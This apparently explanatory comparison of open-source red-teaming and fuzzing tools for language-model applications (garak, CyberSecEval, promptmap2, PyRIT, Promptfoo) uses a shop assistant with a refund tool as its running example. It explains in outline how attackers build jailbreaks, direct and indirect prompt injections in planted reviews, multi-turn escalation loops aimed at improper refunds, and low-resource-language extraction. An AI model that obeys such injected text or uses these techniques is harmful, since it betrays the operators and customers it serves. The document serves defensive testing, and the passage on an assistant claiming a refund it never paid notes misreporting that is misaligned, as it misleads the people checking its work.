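# Open-source red-teaming and fuzzing tools for language-model applications: the 2025 tools compared

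## What red-teaming tools for language-model applications do

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Companies build these models into products such as customer-service chatbots, email assistants and search tools for a firm's own records. Red teaming means attacking such a product to find its failures before users or real attackers do. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) write in *garak* that computer security borrowed the term from warfare.

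Doing this work by hand is slow. Microsoft's AI red team had covered more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that the growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical, so the team wrote and released an open-source tool, PyRIT. By 2025 other free tools included garak (now under the chip maker NVIDIA), CyberSecEval (Meta), FuzzyAI (the security company CyberArk), Giskard and Promptfoo (from companies of the same names), DeepTeam (Confident AI) and a smaller project, promptmap2.

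Testers call the system under attack the target. It may be a bare model or a whole application.

### What an application adds to a model

A shop might run a support assistant on its website that answers customers' questions, looks things up in documents (return policies, product reviews, past orders) and can issue refunds. The language model is only one part of this application. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other usual parts: a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model; an external knowledge base; and filters on inputs and outputs.

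Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The input filter screens the message. The application then searches the document store for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the message and the shop's instructions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, here the refund function. The output filter checks the result, and if it finds no problem, the shop's software sends the reply or issues the refund.

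Much of the trouble starts when the model receives the shop's rules, the customer's complaint and a paragraph from an old document together as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that LLMs often struggle to tell system-level instructions from user data.

A test of the model alone leaves most of this out. The bare model has no customer records to leak and no refunds to pay, so testing it cannot reveal a mistaken refund. It can also raise false alarms, because the shop's input filter may block a message that would defeat the bare model. Bullwinkel and colleagues make both points from experience. One of their operations found an attack that testing the model alone would have missed. The testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to identify an application's internal Python functions. They then used a planted instruction to get a script that ran those functions, and executed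 the script to extract private user data.

The purpose of the product also matters. The same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and a mistake in a patient summary could do far more damage. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which reports on a pilot that began in Singapore in 2025, calls the extensive work on model safety necessary but not sufficient, because each application has its own context and the surrounding systems add points of failure. IMDA recommends testing the application from the outside, as a user would experience it, and then testing its parts. Testing the parts can catch faults that don't show in the answers. The shop's assistant might give the right return period even though its search brought up the wrong document, and the same fault could lead to a wrong answer later.

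### Four ways the assistant can fail

A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid. A customer might use role-play to get the shop's assistant to write abuse or explain how to make a weapon. The text appears under the shop's name, although the shop loses no stock or money this way.

Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types this text into the chat. For example, a customer might write a message that gets the assistant to ignore the refund policy and return the money for an order the customer kept.

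An indirect injection arrives in something the application reads, such as a document, a web page or a tool's output. For example, someone posts a product review containing hidden instructions. Weeks later, another customer asks about the product, and the assistant retrieves the review and follows the instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same kind of attack on an email assistant. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant gives its user a malicious link when summarising the inbox.

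The assistant could also leak another customer's data, such as an address or an order history. If the shop's search doesn't check who is asking, even an ordinary question can bring up a stranger's order. An injection can also cause a leak, so one attack may count as both.

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate techniques, while course notes from Loyola Marymount University list jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Two tools that advertise tests for "prompt injection" may therefore test for different things.

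The best-known ranking of such risks comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, then disclosure of sensitive information, then "excessive agency" (roughly, an application having more power to act than it should). A support assistant that pays refunds faces all three risks. Prompt injection seems to rank first more because experts worry about it than because it has often caused harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* contrasts it with information disclosure, where practitioners' worries closely match real incidents.

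Leaks are easy to produce in a test. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications, and simple requests were enough against the weakly defended ones. An application could refuse a prompt one time and reveal its data in response to the same prompt another time. Language also mattered. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the data out of one application in English, but got it immediately in Khmer.

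### The design the tools share

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval and found much the same architecture in all of them. A source supplies attacks, a connector delivers them to the target, a judge evaluates whether each one worked, and the results go into a report. The tools name these parts differently. In garak, for instance, a "probe" supplies the attacks, and the target is, confusingly, called the "generator".

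Attacks come from three kinds of source:

- A prepared list contains messages that someone wrote or collected before the test, and the tool sends them as they stand.
- An attacker model is a language model that writes the hostile messages during the test, often with a description of the application to work from and the target's last reply to react to.
- A fuzzer makes many variations on a set of starting messages automatically, often with earlier results as a guide.

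The source of the attacks affects how much of the test is about the shop. A general list of jailbreaks contains nothing about its refund policy unless somebody adds it. An attacker model given the information that the assistant can pay refunds may try to get one immediately. Some tools mix sources. For example, garak relies mainly on prepared attacks, but it also has a component that trains an attacker model on conversations that made earlier targets fail.

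The connector determines which system is tested. A developer can connect the tool to the model provider's interface to test the model, or to the shop's own chat service to test the assistant with its filters and documents in place. garak can do either because it accepts any program that takes text and returns text. Derczynski and colleagues add that the program need not contain a language model. Testing indirect injection takes more than a chat connection, because someone also has to put the hostile review into the document store.

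garak calls its judges detectors, PyRIT calls them scorers, and some papers call them evaluators. The simplest ones search the reply for set words or patterns. Others use a classifier, a smaller model that developers have trained to recognise something specific such as toxic text, or they ask an LLM to read the exchange and give a verdict.

The kind of judge needed depends on the failure. To detect a leak, the shop could invent a customer with a distinctive order number and search every reply for that number. Detecting a jailbreak usually requires reading the reply, because it can contain both a refusal and the forbidden content. For refunds, the reply may not be enough, because the assistant can write that it has paid a refund when it has not. The judge therefore needs the record of what the refund tool did. All kinds of judge make mistakes, and Brokman and colleagues found error rates as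 high as 37%.

Most studies quote the attack success rate, which is the number of attacks that the judge counts as successful divided by the number of attempts. For example, 30 successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 15%. The rate can change with a different target, set of attacks or judge.

A measured failure rate of zero can miss rare failures. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a failure, detecting it at least once with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts per type of risk. IMDA's figure for the same failure rate and confidence level, roughly 10,000 prompts, is too low. That many prompts would reveal the failure with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

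The report can be anything from a raw log to a web page with grades. garak writes a log of every prompt, reply and verdict, a shorter log of the successful attacks, and a summary that can be sorted by OWASP category. The full log is worth keeping because it lets a person check the judge's verdicts.

### What counts as a red-teaming tool

Promptfoo's *Top Open Source AI Red-Teaming and Fuzzing Tools in 2025* includes tools that generate adversarial attacks and leaves out plain evaluation frameworks and defensive guardrails. An evaluation framework measures how well an application does its job, such as whether the assistant quotes the right return period. A guardrail is a filter that blocks bad messages in the live product. When the shop red-teams its assistant, the attacks also test the guardrails.

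Benchmarks are harder to separate from red-teaming tools. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, which IMDA compares to an exam. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is different because a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that people have already defined. By that standard, a tool that works through a prepared list is close to a benchmark. IMDA includes CyberSecEval's prompt-injection tests among its recommended benchmarks, while Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, name CyberSecEval, PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo as the most widely adopted frameworks for automated red teaming.

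It seems most useful to define a red-teaming tool as any tool that sends hostile input to a target and evaluates the outcome. Tools that fit this definition differ a lot in how much they can discover that nobody wrote down beforehand.

### The evidence about the tools

Most of the available information about these tools comes from their developers' own papers, documentation and code. These sources are good evidence of what a tool contains and how it works, but weak evidence that it finds more flaws than its rivals. Promptfoo's list compares five tools, and the company discloses that it makes the first one. The list's feature table credits all five with multi-turn attacks, which spread over several messages of a conversation, and marks all five as actively maintained, so those columns don't help readers choose between them. Dheekonda and colleagues, who work at the security company Dreadnode,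 report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout, but that figure covers one model and comes from attacks by the company's own system.

Few outsiders have compared these tools directly. Brokman and colleagues, researchers at Fujitsu, ran four scanners against four models with about 5,000 attack prompts and checked more than a thousand replies by hand. To their knowledge, nobody had published a hands-on comparison before. Because they checked replies by hand, their study is much better evidence of how the tools' judges perform than any feature table. But they used versions of the tools from the second half of 2024, and they tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 without a document store or the ability to issue refunds.

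Controlled experiments hold the target fixed and vary the attack method, so they are the best evidence on whether one way of producing attacks beats another. Their results do not necessarily apply to a tool that offers the same method. Derczynski and colleagues point out that many published attacks exist only as research code and need significant modification to run in a general setting.

Tests on simulated applications and agents (applications in which the model calls tools and acts over several steps) are closer to the shop's case. Testers can plant hostile documents in a simulation without harming a real customer. The results apply to the real product only as far as the simulation resembles it, and the Singapore challenge, for example, deliberately included easy targets.

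Reports of red-teaming in practice show which failures occur in real products, which is the strength of Microsoft's account. They are a weak basis for comparing tools, because a tester who used one tool cannot tell what another would have found, and because companies decide what to publish. For example, IMDA's account of how the testing firm Prism Eval attacked Changi Airport's customer chatbot with an automated tool gives the method and the six categories of harm, but no success rate.

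Project records, such as release notes, code changes and bug reports, are the best evidence of whether anyone still maintains a tool and whether it works with current models. They are little help in assessing how well the tool finds failures, because an actively maintained project can still have an unreliable judge.

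## Tools that run prepared attacks: garak, CyberSecEval and promptmap2

All three tools mainly use attacks written before the test begins, but they were built for different purposes. garak looks for many kinds of failure, CyberSecEval began as a test of whether models write insecure code, and promptmap2 tests the system prompt of a single application.

### One garak run, step by step

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets to it and analysing the replies. garak sends prompts to a language model and analyses its replies. The shop's developer could use it to test whether a customer can override the assistant's instructions.

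The developer starts with the generator, which connects garak to the target. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists ready-made generators for the major model providers, for models on the user's machine and for generic web services. To reach the shop's chat service, the developer writes a short file giving the service's address and message format.

The developer next chooses which probes to run. If the developer names none, garak runs every probe that is active by default, which can take hours, according to *Garak Assess*, a review of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake. The obvious choice for this question is the promptinject family, whose prompts tell the target to ignore its instructions and print a particular string of text.

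The developer can also add a buff, which changes the probe's prompts before garak sends them and returns one or more versions of each. Buffs can lowercase a prompt, paraphrase it, translate it into another language and back, or encode it. Derczynski and colleagues liken this to fuzzing, although a simple buff makes the same change regardless of the target's earlier replies.

garak then sends each prompt five times by default, because a model can give different answers to the same message. Each probe specifies which detectors should check the replies. For promptinject, the detector searches for the string that the attack demanded. Detectors return a score, and under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation* a score of 0.5 or more is a hit, meaning that the attack worked.

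garak writes a log entry when a reply arrives and another once a detector has scored it. At the end it prints a row for each pair of probe and detector. If 100 prompts produced 500 replies and 40 of them contained the string, the row would show 460/500 and a failure rate of 8%. garak marks the row as a fail even if only one reply was a hit.

A hit here means the assistant printed a harmless string on command. That is good evidence that customers can override its instructions, but it doesn't show whether they can get a refund that way. The developer would have to write a separate probe to test that.

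### What the probes test

By December 2026 garak had more than 190 probes. The table gives the main families under the names that garak uses for them.

| Weakness | Probe families | What the probes try to get |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | dan, grandma, tap, goat, fitd | Forbidden content, through role-play, emotional appeals or gradual escalation |
| Prompt injection | promptinject, latentinjection, encoding | Obedience to an attacker's instructions, given openly, inside a document or in coded text |
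| Data leakage | leakreplay, divergence, propile, sysprompt_extraction | Text or personal details from the training data, or the system prompt |
| Harmful content | realtoxicityprompts, lmrc, donotanswer, malwaregen | Abuse, slurs, dangerous advice or malicious code |
| False statements | misleading, snowball, packagehallucination | Support for false claims, wrong answers to hard problems, or the names of software packages that do not exist |
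| Attacks on other software | web_injection, exploitation, ansiescape | Output that harms the program that receives or displays it |
| Agents, pictures and sound | agent_breaker, visual_jailbreak, audio | Misuse of an agent's tools, or obedience to a request in a picture or recording |

Some of these probes matter more to a shop than their names suggest. One of the web probes tries to make the target send a user's conversation to an outside server, and a shop's support chats can contain addresses and order numbers worth stealing. The package probe matters only to applications that give programming advice. Criminals can register a package name that a model has invented and wait for programmers to install it.

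Garak's "data leakage" label is the one most likely to mislead the shop. The leakreplay probes check whether a model can reproduce books and newspaper articles from its training data, not whether the assistant will reveal another customer's order. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not deal with insufficient access controls. Rubinlake reports that garak also includes only a few cases of indirect injection for applications that retrieve documents.

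The 2024 probes were also all in English. This is a serious gap, because one participant in the Singapore challenge quickly extracted data from an application by prompting it in Khmer.

Old attacks can work better on more capable models. In NVIDIA's example, an early GPT-3 model was vulnerable to injections in only two of the encodings that garak tried, while ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model probably couldn't decode most of the messages.

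### How garak decides that an attack worked

In "do anything now" jailbreaks, the attacker asks the model to play a character without rules. A keyword detector searches for phrases that models tend to use when they have accepted the role. The slightly more sophisticated package detector looks up each recommended package in a public index to see whether it exists.

Derczynski and colleagues admit that keyword detectors catch only the problem they were written for. garak therefore also uses classifiers, for instance to spot toxic or misleading text. It uses a language model as judge for some newer probes. garak's documentation recommends different models for attacker, target and judge, because the judge may miss successful attacks if one model fills several roles.

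Derczynski and colleagues print sample hits from a run on GPT-3.5 that show how crude a detector's verdict can be. One prompt broke off in the middle of an offensive nickname for a politician. The model completed the name, then explained that many people consider it derogatory and that critics had called its use racist, but the detector still counted a hit. Another prompt asked for code to read a password file, and the AnyCode detector checked only whether the reply contained code, not whether the code was dangerous.

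That run produced 11,426 hits, too many to check by hand, but a sample would still be worth reading. Derczynski and colleagues say that measuring the detectors' accuracy precisely may require people to label replies separately for each model.

### The attack-generation probe

Most of garak's original probes follow a set plan. The main attempt at a more flexible probe in the garak paper was atkgen, the attack-generation probe, which uses an attacker model.

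To train the attacker, Derczynski and colleagues took a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. They used a toxicity classifier to select those in which the model had produced toxic text, then extracted pairs of a model reply and the human message that followed it. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to generate the human message.

The attacker got some toxic output from all seven models it was tested on, in conversations with five messages from each side. The rate ranged from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an older open model, and was 2.9% for GPT-4. With about 20 conversations per model, 1% is roughly one reply. The same classifier selected the training data and scored the results, so any kind of toxicity it fails to detect is missed in both.

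The attacker also uses only the target's latest reply, so it can't plan an attack that builds over several messages. Its training conversations are outdated, because model developers have used the same collection to teach their models what to avoid. garak can store successful attacks from its own scans, and users can retrain the attacker on them. This design is sensible, but the default has hardly changed. garak's current documentation still lists a GPT-2 attacker with toxicity as its only goal.

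For the shop, then, atkgen might find a way to make the assistant abusive. It won't try to get a refund.

### Grades and comparisons with other models

An 8% failure rate may be good or bad depending on how hard the attacks are, so garak compares the target with a set of reference models. The developers choose recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from any one provider, and run the same probes on them. According to garak's *Calibration*, the target's Z-score is the difference between its pass rate and the reference models' average, divided by the standard deviation of their pass rates (a measure of how much they vary).

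If the reference models pass 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the shop's 92% gives a Z-score of +2, much better than average. But an assistant can get a good Z-score and still fail most of the time, for example if it passes 30% of the time and the reference models average only 20%.

garak can also boil a whole run down to one number between 1 and 5, where 5 is best. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* gives the method:

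1. garak grades each result from 1 to 5 twice, once for the pass rate and once for the Z-score, and keeps the lower grade.
2. It sorts the results into tiers by the importance of the probe and takes the harmonic mean of the grades in tier 1 and in tier 2. This kind of average gives extra weight to low grades.
3. It averages the two tiers, with tier 1 counting double.

Suppose the tier 1 grades are 5, 5 and 1. Their ordinary average is 3.7, but their harmonic mean is 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1), or about 2.1. If tier 2 averages 4, the final score is (2 × 2.1 + 4) / 3, or about 2.8. The single grade of 1 pulls down the whole score, as it should in a security test.

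garak leaves everything below tier 2 out of this number. That includes agent_breaker, the probe that attacks an application's tools. The shop's assistant could fail every attempt on its refund function and keep the same score. The developers themselves call it a security risk to rely on the number without reading the report, and they allow no exceptions.

A more useful recent measure is hit@k, the chance that an attack works at least once in k tries. It matters when an attacker can send the same message again. In an example from garak's documentation, five prompts are each sent five times and each works exactly once, so the success rate is 20% per try but 100% over five tries.

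garak can also upload some or all of the failures from a run to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open archive run by a nonprofit, and it can group its reports by AVID's categories. Uploading is optional, and a shop would probably want to fix a leak before making it public.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The current version of garak is 0.18.0. The tool added audio attacks in 2025 and changed more in 2026. According to Suphi Cankurt's guide *Garak* (2026), version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals, which show how far a success rate might vary by chance. Version 0.15.0 added probes for extracting system prompts, a multi-turn jailbreak probe called GOAT, and agent_breaker.

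With GOAT and agent_breaker, atkgen is no longer garak's main adaptive component. For agent_breaker, the user describes the application's purpose and tools in a file or lets garak query the application for its tools. An attacker model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the model reviews the earlier attempts and tries again in a new conversation, up to five times per tool by default.

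This probe is much closer to what the shop needs, but it is off by default. According to garak's documentation, it checks whether an attack succeeded by talking with the agent, so the developer should compare any hit with the payment records.

NVIDIA researchers presented a scanner of the same name at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026) reports that they trained a small open model as the attacker, using about 5,000 examples from attacks on mock agents. Its attacks succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5.

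Another addition separates how an attack is delivered from what it is meant to achieve, so the grandmother role-play, for instance, can now be tried with many different forbidden requests. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* also describes a check of whether the target will do the forbidden thing when asked directly. If it will, getting the same result with a jailbreak doesn't show that the jailbreak worked. The developers still called the feature experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

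### CyberSecEval: insecure code and more

Meta's CyberSecEval began with a more specific concern, the security holes in some of the code that models write for programmers. For *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) scanned a large body of open-source code for insecure lines and turned what they found into test cases.

In the autocomplete test, the model receives the lines that came just before a mistake and continues the program, as a coding assistant would. In the instruct test, it receives a plain-English request for the same code. A language model wrote these requests from the original code. Both tests check whether the code the model writes is insecure.

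The Insecure Code Detector, the scanner that found the original mistakes, also serves as the judge. It checks code against 189 rules without running it. The rules cover 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. A rule might flag a C function that copies text into memory without checking that it fits.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the detector against code they had labelled by hand. They found that 96% of the code it flagged was insecure, and that it caught 79% of all the insecure code. So for every 100 pieces of code it flags, about 96 are insecure, and it misses roughly 26 other insecure pieces. A model's true rate of insecure code is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than its score.

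These two tests use ordinary programming requests, which a model may answer dangerously, so they are benchmarks rather than attacks. CyberSecEval counts as a red-teaming tool because of its other tests. The first version also asked models for help with cyberattacks. CyberSecEval 2, released in 2024, added prompt injection, abuse of a code interpreter (a tool that runs code the model writes) and the writing of exploits. It also measured how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which penalises a model that stays safe by refusing everything.

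CyberSecEval 3 examined whether models could help with targeted phishing or carry out attacks on their own. The fourth version, in 2025, focused more on defence, testing whether models can repair vulnerable code and analyse malware.

Very little of this applies to the shop's assistant, which doesn't write code. Even the prompt-injection tests come with their own system prompts, such as an instruction to keep a secret, and a question about the reply for a judge model to answer. These tests could help the shop choose between two models before it builds anything. They can't show whether the shop's own instructions would withstand an attack, and they don't include its documents, filters or refund tools.

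### promptmap2: one application's instructions

promptmap2, by the security researcher Utku Şen, starts with exactly what CyberSecEval leaves out. The developer gives it the application's system prompt and chooses a model. promptmap2 loads the prompt into that model and sends it a series of prepared attacks. Some try to extract the system prompt, others try to distract the assistant from its job, and others are jailbreaks or attempts to get hateful or biased text.

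Each promptmap2 attack is a short file that contains the hostile message and the conditions for a pass or a fail. A second model acts as the judge, checking the target's reply against those conditions. The tool calls this model the controller, although it doesn't direct the attack.

The shop's system prompt might limit the assistant to discussing orders and products, and an attack might ask for a poem. If the assistant writes one, the controller records a failure. The developer can then reword the instruction and run the same attacks again, which makes promptmap2 useful while the prompt is still being written.

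But this test leaves out the shop's filters, documents and refund function. promptmap2 can also send its attacks to a live application over the web, which includes the filters in the test. The developer would still have to write any attack on the shop's own return limit.

### Is a fixed list still worth running?

Prepared attacks need no attacker model, so the main cost is the target's replies. They are also repeatable. If the shop rewrites its system prompt on Tuesday and a probe that passed on Monday now fails, the new prompt is the likely cause because the attacks haven't changed. If an attacker model wrote new messages for each run, the failure could also be due to stronger attacks on Tuesday.

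garak's developers warn that its overall score will probably get worse from one version to the next even if the target stays the same, and that users should compare scores only between runs with the same version and settings. Scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared either, according to garak's FAQ. A team that wants to track results over time therefore has to stay on one version, without the attacks added in later ones.

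The main objection to fixed lists of attacks is that model developers can read them too, and can train a model to refuse each published attack without fixing the weakness behind it. Derczynski and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They use the term "dataset rot" for scores that keep rising while less and less of the test reflects current attacks.

Part of the answer is that adding an attack to garak requires only a new probe, and some probes can generate fresh attack text for a particular model. garak also includes atkgen, which learns from past successes. In practice, the ease of adding probes has mattered most, as the growth of the collection shows, while atkgen, with its GPT-2 attacker, looks like a weak solution to the problem it was built for.

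"garak: A Framework for Security Probing Large Language Models" also argues that garak is not a benchmark. It says that a scan should help people explore a system's weaknesses and decide what to allow, and that treating the results as a score would be pointless. This is a fair defence of the 2024 design, but it is hard to reconcile with the Z-scores and 1-to-5 grade that garak has now. The Z-scores do at least help when attacks become outdated, because once every reference model resists an old attack, a target that also resists it gets no more than an average score.

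The objection seems right about passes but much weaker about failures. An assistant may resist a famous jailbreak only because the model's developer had seen it. But if it falls for one, anyone can find that jailbreak online and use it, and the shop has learned something important with little effort. Training against public lists is also less of a problem for attacks the shop writes itself and keeps private, because the model's developer has never seen them.

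## Tools that write attacks for the application: PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard and DeepTeam

PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard and DeepTeam use a language model to write most of their attacks, so they can test a particular shop's rules, such as a 30-day limit on returns. They differ mainly in what the developer must supply. PyRIT needs a goal for each attack, Promptfoo and Giskard need a description of the application, and DeepTeam needs only a choice from its built-in lists.

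### The parts of PyRIT

In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a red-teaming tool for older kinds of machine learning. It didn't suit generative AI, so Microsoft started again and released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) in 2024.

PyRIT is closer to a kit than a finished scanner. Microsoft compares its parts to Lego bricks, which a tester can swap and combine.

| Part | What it does | In a test of the shop's assistant |
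|---|---|---|
| Target | Receives the messages | The shop's chat service |
| Dataset | Supplies starting material, such as prompts and jailbreak templates | A list of things no customer should be able to get |
| Converter | Changes a message before it goes out | Translates a refund request into Khmer |
| Attack strategy | Combines the other parts and runs the attack | A conversation that works up to a refund |
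| Scorer | Judges the reply | Decides whether the assistant granted the refund |
| Memory | Stores conversations and scores | A record that a person can check afterwards |

Converters work much like garak's buffs but cover more formats. One converter can rephrase a prompt in a hundred ways, and others lay text over an image or turn a prompt into a Word document. Testers can also stack them, for example by translating a refund request into Khmer and then turning the Khmer text into a picture. This is probably most useful against filters, because a filter that searches for suspicious English phrases will find none in a picture. If the assistant can't read the result, though, the attack fails for a reason unrelated to security.

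The target doesn't have to be a language model, and one attack can have several targets. This is useful for testing indirect injection. A tester could make the shop's document store the first target and send it a product review with hidden instructions. The tester could then make the assistant the second target and ask it an innocent question about the product.

### A multi-turn attack as a loop

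Some PyRIT attacks consist of a single message, and others run over several turns. Microsoft has the tester begin with an objective, to which the tester can add seed prompts or an earlier conversation to continue from. Suppose the objective is a refund for an order that arrived three months ago:

1. The attacker model reads the objective and writes an opening message, perhaps a polite question about the return policy.
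2. PyRIT runs the message through any converters and sends it to the shop's chat service.
3. The assistant replies, and PyRIT stores the exchange in memory.
4. The scorer compares the reply with the objective. If the assistant has granted the refund, PyRIT records a success and stops.
5. Otherwise the attacker model writes another message in light of the reply, and the loop returns to step 2. It ends without success when it reaches the limit on turns.

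The attacker can build on the assistant's earlier replies. If the assistant mentions that faulty goods are exempt from the 30-day limit, the next message can claim that the goods were faulty. No prepared list would contain that message, because nobody knew in advance what the assistant would say.

Crescendo, an attack from Microsoft research, is a more specific version of this loop. It begins with harmless requests and escalates gradually. If the target refuses, the attack backtracks and tries a different route. Backtracking is easy with a bare model, because the tester sends the whole conversation each time and can leave out the refusal. If the shop's chat service keeps its own copy of the conversation, the tester may have to start a new chat and repeat the earlier messages. Another method, Tree of Attacks, tries several branches and concentrates on the promising ones.

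A mistake by the scorer does more damage in a loop than in a fixed list. If the scorer wrongly reports success on turn two, PyRIT stops, and the attacker never sends the stronger messages it might have written by turn six. If the scorer misses a real success, the attack continues. Rubinlake notes in *PyRIT Assess* that Microsoft itself warns of false positives when language models do the scoring, and tells users to review results before acting on them.

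Each turn needs a message from the attacker, a reply from the target and usually a verdict from another model. Ten turns therefore take about 30 model calls, while a garak prompt with a keyword detector takes one call per try.

### PyRIT since version 1.0

PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026. According to Rubinlake, it reorganised the tool around registries, which are catalogues of the available attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers. It also added some attacks from garak, including web injection.

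The new version renamed several central concepts, including "strategies", which became "techniques", and the code for a converter. Microsoft also removed the code that kept older scripts working and changed how memory stores conversations. Teams with scripts and results from an earlier version have to convert both, and older tutorials may no longer run. Teams starting now avoid this problem if they follow current instructions.

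By December 2026 PyRIT had reached version 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists three ways to use the tool: a command-line scanner, a browser-based graphical interface, and the Python framework itself. PyRIT can reach a whole application through its web interface or by operating a browser.

The scanner runs "scenarios", ready-made packages of attacks, datasets and scorers. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists scenarios for jailbreaks, leakage, scams and cyberattacks, among others, and one from garak. Scenarios make PyRIT much easier to start using, but they are general, so someone at the shop still has to supply the objective about a three-month-old order. Rubinlake similarly calls PyRIT a toolkit for red-team operators, since choosing objectives and scorers takes expertise.

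Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told The Hacker News that PyRIT is best suited to security researchers who examine a system from the outside after it is built (*Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development*, 2026). In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a testing framework built on PyRIT, for engineers who want to write safety tests while they are still building an agent.

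### Promptfoo: what to test and how to deliver it

Promptfoo needs less programming. The developer writes a configuration file, and Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* names four main entries in it:

- The targets are the models or applications under test.
- The plugins decide what to test, such as whether the assistant reveals another customer's order.
- The strategies decide how to deliver the test, for example as a plain request, in coded text or over a long conversation.
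- The purpose is a description of the application in ordinary language.

Promptfoo has more than a hundred plugins. Some draw on existing collections of prompts, including CyberSecEval's. Most of the others use an attacker model to write messages that suit the application's purpose. Each plugin produces five messages by default, so eight plugins produce 40 for the shop before any strategy changes them. The messages are in English unless the developer asks for other languages, and Promptfoo makes a separate set for each language. Asking for English, Khmer and Bengali would produce 120 messages instead of 40.

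The strategies then produce more tests from these messages. The simplest encode the text or put it into a known jailbreak template. Others use a model to rewrite a failed attack. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a loop much like PyRIT's, in which the tool writes follow-up attacks until one works or it reaches the limit on attempts. Promptfoo also offers Crescendo and GOAT, the multi-turn method that garak has adopted too.

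Keeping plugins and strategies separate makes the results easier to interpret. If a plain request for a late refund fails but the same request works after ten messages of escalation, the shop knows that its rule holds against a direct request but not against pressure. If the plain request already works, the problem is simpler, because the attack doesn't need a jailbreak.

Promptfoo's most useful plugin for a shop is probably the one for custom policies. The developer writes a rule in plain language, and the attacker model tries to get the target to break it. One of Promptfoo's examples forbids refunds outside the published return window unless the customer has an exception code that a manager approved. An attacker model given this rule can claim to have a code or say that a manager promised one. Promptfoo recommends writing one rule per policy and stating the exceptions. It also has ready-made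 e-commerce plugins that cover price manipulation, order fraud, card data and attempts to get round compliance rules.

Outside testers can use the same plugins. The security consultancy NVISO, in *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), picked three for an application with tools. One tests for actions the user has no right to take, one for records the user has no right to see, and one for failures to enforce different users' roles. These would suit a shop concerned about improper refunds and the disclosure of other customers' orders. NVISO aimed for complete coverage of access control, which seems too much to expect from three plugins that together start from only 15 messages at the default setting.

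### How the description shapes the test

Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls the application description the most important part of the configuration. The description should specify for the attacker model who the users are, what data and tools they can access, and what the application must not do.

If the shop writes only "customer service chatbot", the attacker model may generate general requests for personal data. A better description would include the assistant's ability to look up orders and pay refunds, the rule that customers may see only their own orders, the 30-day return window, and a few invented order numbers in the shop's usual format. The attacker model could then generate a request for the delivery address on a specific order that belongs to someone else, which is closer to what a real thief would do.

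The judge also uses the description. Confirming a refund is correct for a customer within the 30-day return window but a serious failure for one outside it, and a judge without the return policy cannot reliably tell which case applies. Promptfoo says the main cause of false alarms is a description with too little detail, and it suggests adding a few sample replies marked as passes or failures. The company is well placed to see this pattern but gives no numbers for it. However, the sample configurations for its own e-commerce plugins describe the application in only a few words.

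An application may also need more than one description. Promptfoo lets the developer define contexts, such as a logged-in customer and an administrator, and generates and grades a separate set of tests for each. For example, a refund may be a failure in the customer's chat but normal in the administrator's.

Even with a good description, the judge still needs the refund tool's record to determine whether any money was refunded. The developer can connect Promptfoo to the application through a short script that adds this record to the assistant's reply. This works because Promptfoo grades whatever text the script returns.

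### Which steps call Promptfoo's servers

Promptfoo runs on the developer's machine, but by default some of the work happens elsewhere. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* distinguishes the steps that run locally from those that don't. The table compares these steps for a developer who hasn't set up a model account and one who has supplied an OpenAI key.

| Step | No account set up | With an OpenAI key |
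|---|---|---|
| Writing the attacks | Promptfoo's servers receive the description, the plugin settings and the developer's email address | The developer's OpenAI account does the work, except for plugins and strategies that need Promptfoo's servers |
| Sending the attacks to the application | The developer's machine does this | The developer's machine does this |
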